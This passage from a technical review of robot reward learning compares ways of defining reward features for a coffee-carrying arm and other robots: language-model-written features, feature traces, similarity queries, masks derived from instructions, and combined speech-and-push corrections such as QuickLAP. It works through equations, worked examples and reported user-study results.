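Suppose the owner keeps a dead phone on the desk as a coaster. When the owner says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX protects all electronics, so the robot avoids the one place where the mug belongs. The owner then says "The phone is fine," but FLEX has no operation that narrows a feature. MASK could remove the electronics feature, but that would also remove the laptop's protection. ADD could put back a feature for the laptop alone, but GENERALIZE runs straight afterwards and might broaden it again. ADD could instead create a separate phone feature, and demonstrations could then give it a weight that cancels the unwanted penalty. The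 experiments never required such a repair. Better language models would write more reliable code, but they couldn't infer from general knowledge that this owner uses the phone as a coaster.

The remedy is to ask the person. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) uses a language model to guess the preference behind a demonstration, and queries the person when the model is uncertain which of several guesses is right. This helps when the right preference is among the guesses, but not when the model is confident in a wrong one, as it probably would be about the phone.

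Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for the doubt in the demonstrations instead. They extend the noisily rational model by giving each feature its own reliability β:

P(τ | θ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂Φ₂(τ) + …).

Only the product βθ affects the demonstrations. If the mug passes the laptop at widely varying distances, the owner may not care about the laptop (θ₁ near 0) or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright (β₁ near 0). More demonstrations of the same kind cannot show which is true. The robot compares each feature's variation with simulations in which a planner did or did not account for that feature. If the variation is suspiciously large, the robot says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for new demonstrations that take this into account. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more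 informative demonstrations after such an explanation than after watching the robot or receiving no guidance.

This is a strong practical argument for named features, since a person would hardly understand a robot that said it was uncertain about Ψ₁. But Merker and colleagues also use a language model to predict which features will matter, partly to spare people pointless questions. That step may exclude an unusual preference before the robot can ask about it.

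### What "even further" says about the weights

The owner sees the mug still passing too close to the laptop and says "Stay even further away from the laptop." ADD adds nothing because the robot already has a feature for the laptop, and MASK keeps that feature because it is clearly relevant. The list of features stays the same, and so does the robot's behaviour until somebody demonstrates again. The owner has said exactly what is wrong, but FLEX assumes that a correction depends only on which features matter and discards what it says about how much. ExTraCT has a similar gap, since it pushes the path equally hard for "a bit" and "a lot".

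The FLEX paper acknowledges this limitation and proposes dropping the assumption. Abi Nader and colleagues already treat an utterance as evidence about both the weights and which features are relevant. If their approach were combined with features that a language model writes on request, the phrase "even further" would change the weight directly and immediately. The reversed sign in "distance_to_book" would then be dangerous, because there would be no demonstration to correct the weight's direction.

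## The view that features are better shown than told

A feature described in words fails if the language model misunderstands the person, or if the code doesn't compute what its name suggests. The owner can avoid both problems by moving the robot's arm by hand. The demonstration consists of positions in the robot's own state, so no program has to work out what "laptop" refers to or which formula to use for "distance". The owner can also show how close is too close by stopping where the mug is far enough away.

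Researchers who take this view ask for movements designed to teach a feature, because ordinary demonstrations of a task teach features poorly. In a good demonstration, the mug never passes over the laptop, so the robot learns little about the states its owner most wants it to avoid. A demonstration also reflects several features weighed against each other, so the robot has to work out the features and their weights together. A movement designed to teach one feature can start right above the laptop, and the robot can learn the weights later.

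### From a push to a new feature

In Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), the method of Bobu and colleagues, the lesson starts when a person pushes the arm and the robot cannot explain why. The robot compares the push with the gentlest one that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

confidence ∝ 1 / (‖push‖² − ‖gentlest equivalent push‖²).

Suppose the robot's only feature is the mug's height, and the owner pushes the arm 3 units sideways, away from the laptop, and 1 unit down. The squared size of this push is 3² + 1² = 10. Pushing 1 unit straight down, with a squared size of 1, would have changed the height just as much. Height doesn't explain the extra effort, a difference of 9, so the robot's confidence is low. If the confidence is below a set threshold, the robot stops and asks the owner to teach it a feature.

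This test can miss a gap. In the earlier example of a notebook under route B, pushing the arm to the right was also an efficient way to move the mug away from the laptop. A robot with a laptop feature would attribute that push to the laptop with high confidence and change the wrong weights.

To teach the laptop feature, the owner places the gripper directly above the laptop and moves it outwards until the distance is comfortable. This is a feature trace, a movement along which the feature only gets weaker. The owner repeats it in several directions and from several heights. The owner never has to assign a number to a position, which people do unreliably.

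A neural network φ then learns to compute the feature from the state. For any two states s and s′, let

P(s > s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′))

be the probability that the feature is stronger in s. Training minimises

loss = −Σ log P(s > s′) − λ Σ [log P(s > s′) + log P(s′ > s)].

The sum before λ covers every pair of states in the same trace, where s is the earlier state, and makes the values fall along the trace. The sum after λ covers pairs of starting states from different traces, and pairs of final states. A pair's contribution to this second sum is smallest, at 1.39, when its two values are equal, and rises to 2.25 when they differ by 2.

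A few traces provide a lot of training data. Traces on the real arm averaged 31 states, which gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs per trace. Ten traces give 4,650 ordered pairs but only 90 pairs of starts or ends, so Bobu and colleagues set λ to 10 to keep the ordered pairs from outweighing the equality term.

The equality term can keep height out of the laptop feature. Suppose one trace starts 10 centimetres above the laptop and another starts 40 centimetres above it. A mixture of closeness and height would have different values at the two starts, which raises the loss. But if the owner starts every trace at the same height and lets the arm rise on the way out, a mixture fits the traces as well as the intended feature does. The traces therefore avoid the ambiguity of the matrix A only if the teacher varies the properties that shouldn't affect the feature.

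The robot adds the finished feature to its list with a weight of zero. It then returns to the push it couldn't explain and applies the update rule of Bajcsy and colleagues, changing only the weight of the feature that the push affected most. That feature is now the new one, so the push no longer distorts the weights of the others.

### How well people teach with traces

In tests on a real robot arm, an expert taught six features. Height above the table and distance from the laptop needed only four traces each. A feature for staying out of the space between two objects was harder, and the network learned only its general shape from ten traces.

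When the network's input included both positions and the gripper's orientation, it often learned from quantities that happened to change along the traces. The researchers therefore helped it by supplying only positions for most features, and only orientation for keeping a cup upright. An automatic rule for making this choice was right about 85 per cent of the time. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could otherwise ask the person which measurements are relevant, in which case the person would be teaching partly by telling.

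The researchers compared FERL with deep inverse reinforcement learning, which trains one network to compute the reward from the raw state. This method received more recorded states than FERL did. In one set of tests, the robot already had two features and lacked a third. In the other, it had none. There, FERL used up to ten traces per feature plus one to three demonstrations, while deep inverse reinforcement learning used 10 to 30 demonstrations. The table summarises how close the learned rewards came to the true one.

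| Who taught the features | One feature missing | All features learned from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| expert, on the real arm | FERL better | FERL better with two or three features; similar with one, given enough data |
| novices, on a simulated arm | FERL better | no reliable difference |

The novices were 12 people with technical backgrounds. They gave ten traces per feature by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, because the pandemic ruled out using the real one. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. A single novice feature was good enough to help a robot that already had the others, but the errors evidently mattered more when the whole reward was built from novices' features.

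The comparison disadvantages FERL because deep inverse reinforcement learning always used an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. But it also favors FERL, because experts supplied the corrections and demonstrations that set its weights. No novice taught a complete reward, so the results support using traces to add missing features more than using them to build a whole reward.

In *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions*, by Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues, when a user steps in, the robot also learns a feature that explains its failure. In an experiment with 48 people and household tasks, adding such features improved the robot's performance and people's ratings of workload, usability and trust. The comparison was with a robot that gained no feature, so the experiment confirms that missing features are worth adding but doesn't test whether showing a feature works better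 than describing it.

### Asking which movements are alike

An owner can trace a feature only after singling it out. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) drops this requirement. The robot shows a person three trajectories, and the person picks the two that are most similar. If people judge similarity by the features they care about, a network can learn those features from enough answers, even when nobody could list them.

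The network gives each trajectory an embedding, and d is the squared distance between two embeddings. For a similar pair A and P and an odd one out N, training minimises

loss = max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0),

together with the same expression with A and P swapped. The loss is zero once N is farther from A than P is, by a margin of at least α. Similar trajectories therefore move together in the space and dissimilar ones move apart.

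This leaves the axes free to rotate. Suppose two trajectories both have height 1, but one has laptop distance 3 and the other has laptop distance 1. Their squared distance is 4. In terms of the mixtures Ψ₁ and Ψ₂, they lie at (2.83, −1.41) and (1.41, 0), and their squared distance is still 4. Every pair of trajectories is equally far apart in both descriptions, so answers to similarity questions cannot show that the features are laptop distance and height rather than the mixtures. The answers do restrict how far the space can stretch along one direction relative to another, which the choices in the earlier examples could not do.

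After a simulated person answered 1,000 questions, SIRL predicted preferences better than networks trained on recordings alone or on the preferences of several simulated people. After only 100 questions, it did no better than an untrained network on the simulated arm.

Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions about a robot arm moving near a table and a laptop. The shared space trained on their answers predicted the true features about twice as well as an untrained network's, and it also predicted people's preferences better. It worked almost as well for a person whose answers were left out of the training. A manufacturer could therefore collect the answers from many people, as with the sentences of Yang and colleagues. But the improvement was much smaller than in simulation, and an untrained network is a weak baseline.

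A similarity judgement can also depend on preferences. If one pair of trajectories matches in laptop distance and another pair matches in height, a person has to decide which match matters more. Some participants reported struggling with this. Bobu and colleagues had described the two features beforehand, and they acknowledge that they "almost 'engineered'" the participants' internal representation. The study therefore didn't test whether the method can recover features people have never put into words, which is its main attraction.

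### Learning from what people try out

Answering a hundred similarity questions is tedious, and the robot doesn't behave any better until later. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) instead uses data that people produce anyway when they customise a robot, by browsing its behaviours and trying the ones that look promising.

Their robot, a small wheeled machine called Kuri, finds objects around a room. Twenty-five people chose the videos, sounds and head movements it would use to signal, for example, that it was searching or had found an item. They could browse up to 100 options at a time and test any of them on the robot. The researchers put the options each person tried in one group and those the person ignored in another. They then trained a network with the same kind of loss as SIRL, using two behaviours from one group and one from the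 other.

Each person tried about 73 behaviours on average, taking 9 seconds for each. The interface also let people choose a favourite from three options, which took 27 seconds. Exploration therefore produced more data and took less time per action, but an ignored option is weak evidence because the person may not have noticed it.

Dennler and colleagues tested the features on 42 new people, who ranked sets of five behaviours. They measured how quickly a weighted sum of features came to match each person's favourite, for three kinds of signal and five sizes of feature set. A method using the exploration data came first in 13 of the 15 cases. In 12 of those, the best version also trained the network to rebuild the behaviours from their features. The researchers say that only experiment can determine which combination suits a given kind of data.

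When a neural network computed the reward, an untrained network predicted rankings for head movements as well as the best exploration-based networks did. Head movements were the signals closest to an arm's motion, so the advantage of exploration-based networks may not carry over fully to the mug. The idea also depends on novelty, because owners who have already found behaviours they like have little reason to explore.

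### When a feature matters only sometimes

An owner may want the mug far from the laptop when it is full and not care when it is empty. A single weight on laptop distance can't express this. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, keep the weight fixed and teach the robot to adjust the feature's value to the situation. If φ(s) is the mug's distance from the laptop in state s, a network computes a calibrated feature

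φ′(φ(s), s),

which depends on the distance and on everything else in the state, including how full the mug is. For an empty mug, φ′ should be the same at every distance.

The robot shows a person two states and asks in which one it better respects a named feature, such as distance from the stove, given the context. The person can also answer that the two are equal. These "equal" answers teach the robot when a feature doesn't matter, and they count ten times as much as other answers in the training loss.

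In simulation, the researchers prepared each method with 100 questions and then gave it five comparisons from a new user. In the task with the biggest gain, where only stove distance depended on context, the calibrated method's learned reward predicted 80.2 per cent of the user's other choices. The best alternative, trained on ordinary preferences, predicted 65.3 per cent. But the calibrated method started with information about which feature depended on context and used all 100 questions on that feature. When context affected all three features and each method had 300 questions, the calibrated method led by between 3.9 and 9.3 percentage points.

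The simulated robot did not fully learn the paper's leading example, that distance from the stove is irrelevant when the stove is off. Heat varied continuously, so randomly chosen states almost never had the stove exactly off. The problem did not recur with people, when the researchers used a few fixed heat levels.

Twelve people taught the robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how a stove's heat should affect its distance from the stove. On a scale from 4 to 28, they rated the unadjusted feature 12.3 on average. The average rose to 19.4 after 25 questions and 22.3 after 50, then hardly changed. Answering 100 questions took 8 to 10 minutes, so about five minutes per feature was enough.

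The preferences varied even in this narrow setting. Most people wanted sharper utensils kept farther away, but some set a fixed personal zone, and some didn't care about spoons and spatulas. One person wanted the hand to keep away from a hot stove unless it held a spatula. A language model that predicts the most common preference would be right for about half of these people, and a few minutes of teaching can convey what the others want.

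### What an arm movement leaves out

Traces suit features that change as the arm moves, such as distance, height and tilt, but not "fragile", because a glass is equally fragile wherever the gripper is. The owner could trace distance from one wine glass, and with more traces the robot might learn to track that glass when it is moved around the desk. It still wouldn't learn to keep clear of a porcelain bowl. For that, somebody would have to show it many fragile and sturdy objects, and its state would need to include something that distinguishes them, such as their material.

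"Private" is even harder to demonstrate. An owner can guide the arm's camera away from a letter, but no arm position can show whether the letter is private, because that depends on what it contains and who will see the pictures. The owner can say "Keep the camera off anything private" in a few seconds, and a language model will at least recognise that a bank statement is private.

Showing has limits even for qualities of movement. A feature in FERL depends on one state at a time, and in the experiments a state contained positions and orientations but no speeds. The network therefore could not represent "less nervously", which depends on how positions change over time. SIRL and the exploration method could represent it because they work with whole trajectories. Bobu and colleagues give comfort as an example of a feature so abstract that people might know they want it but not know how to trace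 it.

The effort also grows with the number of features. Teaching five features with ten traces each requires the owner to move the arm fifty times before demonstrating anything about the features' relative importance. Similarity questions avoid this repetition, but they produce a space whose coordinates nobody can identify.

### What happened to the names

Someone who deliberately teaches a feature usually knows what to call it. After tracing distance from the laptop, the owner could simply say "laptop", and the robot would have both a word and the quantity it refers to. In a similarity space there is no such moment, since each answer may involve several features at once. All four lines of research had words available, but only one made any use of them in training:

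| Kind of lesson | Words available | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| feature traces | researchers explained each feature to the novices | none |
| similarity questions | researchers described both features to participants | none |
| exploration | participants could type search terms to find behaviours | none |
| calibrated features | each question named its feature, and participants wrote down their preferences | the name determined which feature an answer trained; the written preferences went unused |

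Bobu and colleagues call explaining the feature to the novices crucial for giving everyone the same understanding of it, so even in the clearest case of showing, somebody first told the teacher what to show. Researchers also used named features to evaluate SIRL, by fitting a linear mapping from its space to known features such as laptop distance. A robot would need this labelling step to understand "farther from the laptop", but the researchers used it only to score the space.

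The most obvious missed opportunity is the participants' written preferences, which Forsey-Smerek and colleagues used only to sort participants into groups. One participant wrote "The sharper the utensil the further away" before answering 100 questions to teach much the same thing. A language model could have turned each sentence into a first version of the calibrated feature, and the questions could then have covered what the sentence omitted, such as how far away a fork should be.

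Recording a name would take little effort, but the robot would also need to know whether the feature's value rises or falls with the quantity named. In the FERL experiments, the researchers described both the table feature and the laptop feature as distances, but only the table feature's value rises with distance. The laptop feature's value falls with distance, as does that of the sample feature "distance_to_book". The traces make this easy to fix, because the robot can return to the two ends of a trace and ask which is "farther".

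A name for a feature would also let the robot ask people to demonstrate that feature. When Merker and colleagues had a robot say which feature it was unsure about, most participants concentrated on that feature in their next demonstrations. Participants who watched the robot's flawed behaviour often picked the wrong feature. Naming the feature improved the learned reward only when the robot also gave that feature more weight in interpreting the demonstrations. The extra weight was justified because the robot had told people what to attend to.

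## The view that words should pick the features and behaviour should set the weights

In the study of calibrated features, the written preferences, which went unused, listed what mattered, and the participants' answers to the robot's questions supplied the amounts. Some researchers design their methods this way, using the owner's words to select the features that matter and the owner's behaviour to work out how much each one matters.

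This view is appealing because naming the features that matter can rule out most of the possible preferences. The simulation by Hwang and colleagues has 242 possible preferences, or about 7.9 bits of uncertainty. If the robot learns that only the laptop matters, two remain (near or far), and one clear demonstration can decide between them. Words are less useful for specifying amounts. "Keep the cup away from my laptop" suits an owner who wants 10 centimetres of clearance as well as one who wants 50, but the two would demonstrate quite different paths past the laptop.

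FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, divides the work similarly, but it also has a language model write new features, whereas the methods in this section use words to select features from a fixed list.

### Erasing what the instruction leaves out

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to imitation, in which a robot copies demonstrated actions without learning a reward. Its method, LGA, turns the camera image into a list of the objects in view. GPT-4 receives the instruction and labels each type of object and each colour as relevant or irrelevant to the task. LGA then produces an image that shows where the relevant objects are and leaves everything else blank. The robot learns from these images and never receives the instruction itself.

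The demonstrations supply what the instruction leaves out. Given the instruction "rotate something I can put food in", GPT-4 can infer that a pan qualifies, and the demonstrations show how far to turn it.

In 13 simulated scenarios, LGA needed fewer demonstrations than imitation from full images. Eighteen people took significantly longer to choose the relevant features by hand than to check GPT-4's choices, and the resulting robots did about equally well. One demonstration per task was enough for a real Spot robot to fetch fruit and throw away a drink.

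Erasing objects from the scene is risky when the instruction is incomplete. Nothing in "throw away the can" indicates that GPT-4 should keep a laptop in the scene. If the laptop is erased and the owner's demonstrations go round it, the robot can't see what they are avoiding. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, when two demonstrations differ but their masked scenes are the same, the robot assumes that the owner has an unstated preference. It then gives a language model descriptions of both full scenes and asks for preferences that would explain the difference in behaviour, such as "avoid electronics".

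### A penalty instead of an eraser

Hwang and colleagues keep the whole state and discourage the robot from using the irrelevant parts. Their method, Masked IRL, gives GPT-4o the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers in the state, and GPT-4o returns a mask that marks which numbers are relevant. For "Stay away from the laptop", an accurate mask has ones for the positions of the gripper and the laptop and zeros for everything else.

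A neural network r computes the reward of each state s, and training adds a penalty whenever an irrelevant number affects that reward:

masking loss = Σ over s and j of (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|.

Here mⱼ is the mask's value for number j, so relevant numbers contribute nothing. The change is a random amount between 0 and 1. The full training loss is

loss = −log P(demonstrations) + λ × masking loss,

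where the probability comes from the noisily rational model and λ was 10 in simulation.

In the example of the two routes past the laptop, demonstrations of route A fit two sets of weights equally well. The weights (1, 0) describe an owner worried about the laptop, and (0, 1) describe an owner who wants the coffee within reach. Suppose a mask marks closeness to the person as irrelevant. Changing that feature by 0.5, the average size of the random change, leaves the reward unchanged under (1, 0) but changes it by 0.5 under (0, 1). With λ = 10, the penalty therefore adds 5 to the loss for each state under (0, 1). Because the demonstrations favour neither set of weights, even a much smaller penalty would be enough to select (1, 0).

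In the real system, the mask covers positions instead of finished features, so the robot can still learn the wrong reward. An accurate mask keeps the gripper's position because every request about distance involves it. If the person always stands on the right of the desk, a reward for moving the mug to the right fits the demonstrations without using the person's position. Only demonstrations with the objects in different places can rule out that reward. The simulated data had 20 arrangements, but an owner's desk may have only one.

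The mask also doesn't encode whether the robot should stay close to the laptop or away from it, because both instructions involve the same numbers. The network gets that information separately, from a text encoder that turns the instruction into an embedding. The embedding rescales and shifts the 19 numbers before the network computes the reward. One network can therefore serve many owners and compute a separate reward for each instruction.

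### When the mask is wrong

An alternative to the penalty is to delete every number marked irrelevant by setting it to zero. If GPT-4o wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, deletion prevents the network from computing the distance to the laptop, however many demonstrations show the mug going round it. With the penalty, the network can still use the laptop's position if doing so improves the fit to the demonstrations by more than it adds to the masking loss.

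Hwang and colleagues compared both versions with a network that received the instruction's embedding but no mask. When the masks were perfect, deletion and the penalty both beat the unmasked network. When GPT-4o wrote the masks, deletion performed poorly, especially with many demonstrations, while the penalty kept its advantage. This would be expected if the network was using the demonstrations to correct for bad masks.

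### What a path adds to "Stay away"

"Stay away" doesn't name an object, so GPT-4o can't derive a precise mask from it, but the demonstration may show what the owner means. Route A takes the mug away from the laptop and towards the person. The path alone doesn't show which of these the owner wants, and "Stay away" could refer to either the laptop or the person. Together they indicate the laptop, because route A doesn't stay away from the person. If the owner had said "Stay close" while demonstrating the same path, the robot would have concluded that the owner meant the person.

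To draw such conclusions automatically, Hwang and colleagues give GPT-5 the short instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. They ask GPT-5 to complete the instruction so that the completed version explains the difference between the paths. GPT-5 may return two completions if both fit. GPT-4o then writes masks for the completed instructions.

The prompt includes some conventions about geometry. For example, if a path passes high over both the table and the laptop, the prompt's sample answer is "Stay away from the table", on the grounds that a laptop is flat and people care about their horizontal distance from it. An owner who lifted the mug to protect the laptop from splashes would be misunderstood.

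In the test, some instructions omitted the object ("Stay close") and others omitted the relation ("Table"). The true preference always concerned the distance to one of three objects. GPT-5 gave an average of 1.12 completions per instruction, and its answers included the right one 76.4 per cent of the time. Guessing among three objects, or between near and far, would succeed about 42 per cent of the time.

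The next table shows how good the resulting masks were. Precision is the share of kept numbers that were relevant, recall is the share of relevant numbers that the mask kept, and F1 combines the two.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ambiguous | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| clarified by GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Clarification removed many irrelevant numbers but also a few relevant ones, probably because a wrong guess about the object excludes the right one. Deleting numbers makes such an error permanent, so clarification works well with the penalty.

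### How many demonstrations the masks saved

The main simulation trained each network on 40 preferences and then adapted it to 30 new ones. The score was the share of trajectory pairs in which the learned reward favoured the same trajectory as the true one. The unmasked network needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL, and the version with deletion needed up to 33 per cent more. Masked IRL did well with as few as five demonstrations per preference.

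When instructions were ambiguous, Masked IRL with clarification scored 21.4 per cent higher on new preferences than the unmasked network without clarification. This figure is somewhat inflated because Hwang and colleagues ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate round.

A larger reservation is that a program generated the simulation's instructions from the true weights, so every clear instruction mentioned exactly the features that counted. Real owners may forget to mention one of those features, or mention something that isn't on the list.

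In the test on a real arm, two human experts guided the arm through 1,200 demonstrations, covering 50 preferences and 12 arrangements of the objects. The robot then had to choose the best of a set of recorded trajectories for preferences it had not trained on. Its shortfall from the best available reward was 44.8 per cent smaller than the unmasked network's when GPT-4o wrote the masks, and 59.4 per cent smaller when the masks were perfect. The method therefore tolerates the imprecision of real arm movements.

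But these experiments provide little evidence about whether behaviour should set the weights. Every true weight was +1, −1 or 0, and a clear instruction gives both the feature and the sign. "Stay away from the laptop" therefore specified the reward completely, and the demonstrations mainly taught the network how to compute things like distance from 19 numbers. Testing the view's claim about behaviour requires preferences whose weights differ in size.

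### Combining a push with a sentence

Abi Nader and colleagues provide such a test with QuickLAP, which learns from a person who corrects the robot and speaks at the same time. Suppose a car is heading too close to a traffic cone. The driver steers away and says "Stay away from the cones!", and the car happens to end up better centred in its lane. Bajcsy and colleagues' update rule uses only the steering, so it would raise the weights on both cone distance and lane position.

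QuickLAP sends the sentence to a language model twice. The first call returns a relevance mask. The second returns two numbers for each feature, a shift μ (how much the sentence suggests changing the weight) and a confidence m between 0 and 1.

Let x be the change in one feature's weight. QuickLAP scores each possible x by its log-probability:

log P(x) = xΔΦ − Λx²/2 − (μ − x)²/(2σ²) + constant.

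The first term comes from the noisily rational model of the push, where ΔΦ is how much the push changed the feature. The second is the prior, which holds the weight near its old value with a strength set by Λ. Λ is small for features the mask marks as relevant and large for the rest. The third term treats μ as a noisy measurement of the change the person wants. Its variance σ², roughly ((1 − m)/m)² in the simplest setting, is small when the language model is confident.

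At the most probable x, the slope of this expression is zero:

ΔΦ − Λx + (μ − x)/σ² = 0.

Multiplying by σ² and solving for x gives the update:

x = (σ²ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1).

If the language model's reading is completely uncertain, σ² is very large and x is close to ΔΦ/Λ, which is the rule of Bajcsy and colleagues with a step size of 1/Λ. If the reading is certain, σ² is close to zero and x is close to μ, regardless of the push.

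Suppose the driver's steering at the cone raised both features by 0.4. The language model proposes raising the cone's weight by 1, with fairly high confidence, and proposes no change for lane position.

| Feature | Λ | σ² | ΔΦ | μ | Change with push and words | Change with push alone (Λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| distance from the cone | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | (0.04 + 1) / 1.1 = 0.95 | 0.4 |
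| lane position | 100 | 10 | 0.4 | 0 | (4 + 0) / 1001 = 0.004 | 0.4 |

The sentence more than doubles the change the driver wanted and almost eliminates the accidental change. The two values of σ² correspond to confidences of about 0.76 and 0.24.

The experiments used stricter settings than this example. An irrelevant feature had a Λ of about a million, so a wrong zero in the mask practically froze the weight, regardless of the push. In this respect, QuickLAP is closer to deleting a feature than to penalising it, as Masked IRL does. The harm is limited, though, because each mask applies to a single correction and the next remark gets a new mask.

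QuickLAP also caps the size of μ at five times that of ΔΦ to prevent unstable jumps. If a push leaves a feature unchanged, the cap reduces μ to zero, so no sentence can alter that feature's weight. An owner who says "Stay even further away from the laptop" therefore has to push the arm as well.

### How much did the mask contribute?

Abi Nader and colleagues tested QuickLAP with simulated users in four driving scenes and on a simulated arm. The arm had to carry a block past an obstacle to a goal, and pushing the arm away from the obstacle often moved it farther from the goal too. The error measures how much the proportions of the learned weights differ from those of the true weights, ignoring overall size.

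| Scene | Push alone | Words choose the features, push sets the change | Full QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| robot arm | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.044 |
| two lanes, cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 |
| two lanes, cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 |
| three lanes, cone, puddle and car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 |
| four lanes, several obstacles | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 |

When QuickLAP is compared with the push alone, the abstract's claim that it cuts the error by over 70 per cent holds for two of these five scenes.

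The middle version uses the mask but discards μ, so it follows the strict view that words should only pick the features and behaviour should set the weights. It improved on the push alone in every scene, but it achieved less than half of the full method's improvement across the four driving scenes and almost none of it on the arm. The rest came from letting the words also suggest how much to change the weights.

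This is evidence against a strict division, but it isn't conclusive. The full method can also take much larger steps than the masked push, because μ can be five times as large as ΔΦ. Larger steps for the masked push might have closed some of the gap.

Vague remarks helped nearly as much as precise ones. The average error across the driving scenes was 0.17 with "Steer clear of the cone", 0.28 with "Be careful" and 0.51 with the push alone.

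Another version, language-only, kept μ but removed the push from the update. It did as well as full QuickLAP in simulation, with an error of 0.043 on the arm and 0.202 in the four-lane scene. From the simulation results alone, the push might seem unnecessary.

### Twelve experts and fifteen drivers

In a pilot study, twelve expert users corrected the simulated arm with a three-dimensional mouse while speaking into a microphone. As in simulation, both versions that used language had lower errors than the version that used only the push, and the two did about equally well.

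In the second study, Abi Nader and colleagues recruited 15 non-expert users from the local campus community, who drove a simulated car with a real steering wheel. Each participant first watched the ideal driving, then taught the car with each of the three methods, in a different scene each time.

| Average result | Push alone | Language-only | Full QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| error in the learned weights | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
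| participants' ranking (3 is best) | 1.67 | 1.80 | 2.53 |
| understood what I wanted | 2.03 | 3.40 | 3.83 |
| worked with me | 2.40 | 3.23 | 3.50 |
| easy to use | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.53 |

Full QuickLAP had significantly lower error and ranked significantly better than either alternative. Participants also rated it higher than the push alone for understanding them and working with them, but the differences in ease of use were not significant. The bottom three rows use a seven-point scale, so even the best ease-of-use score was low.

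The language-only version lost its advantage because people spoke differently from the simulated users. The simulated users' remarks were about the obstacle, so they closely matched a feature. The participants often asked for a manoeuvre, such as "move to the right lane". The car had a feature for keeping to the centre of a lane but none for being in a particular lane, so the language model had to guess the reason for the request. When it outputs low confidence in such a guess, the update relies mainly on the steering.

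The push and the words could also compensate for each other's mistakes. One participant said "stay away" while accidentally steering towards the obstacle, and the words reduced the effect of the mistake. Another pronounced "cone" as "coin", and the language model interpreted the word correctly because the scene contained a cone and no coin.

The experts and the drivers used different machines, so the contrast between the two studies may not be due to expertise alone. But the language-only version had also performed about as well as full QuickLAP in the simulated driving scenes, which suggests that the phrasing was responsible rather than the car. With real drivers, full QuickLAP reduced error by only 21 per cent relative to using the push alone, compared with an average of 59 per cent across the simulated driving scenes.

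### What the language-only version knew

The name "language-only" is misleading. This version left the push out of the update, but its prompts still listed how much the driver's push had increased or decreased each feature. A remark such as "Be careful" is much easier to interpret when the same prompt shows that the driver has just moved away from a cone.

In an appendix, Abi Nader and colleagues report a test in which the language model received the remark without the feature changes or the current weights. It could no longer identify what vague commands such as "Stay away!" referred to, and its error was much higher than full QuickLAP's in both driving and manipulation. The good results for vague remarks in simulation therefore depended on the push. Abi Nader's group leaves a comparison with speech-only users to future work.

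Showing the push to the language model also has a drawback. The update treats μ and ΔΦ as separate pieces of evidence, but μ now depends partly on ΔΦ. If a driver's hand slips and the language model interprets the slip as part of the request, the slip affects the weight twice, through both μ and ΔΦ. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the model's suggestions are correct on average and that its confidence is meaningful, but acknowledge that ensuring this is an open problem.

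### Who named the features?

QuickLAP's driving prompts list each feature with a short explanation, such as "Safe distance from traffic cones" for "cone_distance". The descriptions for the arm also give the direction, as in "higher = farther", which prevents the sign error that a name like "distance_to_book" makes easy. The prompt for Masked IRL labels the 19 numbers as positions of the human, the laptop and so on. It also explains how to find the entry in the gripper's rotation matrix that shows whether the cup is upright. In LGA's simulated tests, the simulator supplied the names of the objects.

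All three methods therefore show that words can select among meanings designers have already attached to the robot's quantities, but not that words can give meaning to a quantity that has none. If the person's position appeared in the prompt only as "number 13", GPT-4o would have no basis for keeping or dropping it.

A robot can sometimes select features without words. *TransMASK* (2026) describes a robot that learns a mask from demonstrations alone, as part of learning to imitate them. The mask distributes a fixed total weight over the parts of the state, so any weight on an irrelevant part leaves less for the parts that help to predict the demonstrated actions. The method needs the parts to be separate but not named. But it can't distinguish the laptop from the person if they always move together in the demonstrations, so the robot would still need the owner's sentence in that case.

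Features also need names when the robot gives the explanation, as in the work of Merker and colleagues. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies a similar approach to preference comparisons instead of demonstrations. In its user study, the robot could introduce ten comparisons with an explanation that named the uncertain feature.

The mixtures Ψ₁ and Ψ₂ don't even separate distance from height, so a mask can't select distance alone. Suppose the owner says "farther from the laptop" and pushes the mug 1 unit away from it, accidentally lowering it by 0.5. The right update adds 1 to the weight on distance and leaves the weight on height alone. The push changes Ψ₁ by 0.35 and Ψ₂ by −1.06. A mask that keeps only Ψ₁ adds 0.25 to the weights on both distance and height. A mask that keeps only Ψ₂ adds 0.75 to the weight on distance and subtracts 0.75 from the weight on height. A mask that keeps both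 adds 1 to the weight on distance but also subtracts 0.5 from the weight on height because of the accidental lowering.

QuickLAP's mathematics could handle this case if the robot knew which direction in feature space represented "height". The prior could then hold the weights firmly along that direction, instead of holding one coordinate, and let them change along the direction for distance. A probe or the shared space of Yang and colleagues could supply these directions. If the features were written as code, the existing mask would work, provided that each piece of code measured the feature it is named after.

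## What people say when they correct a learner

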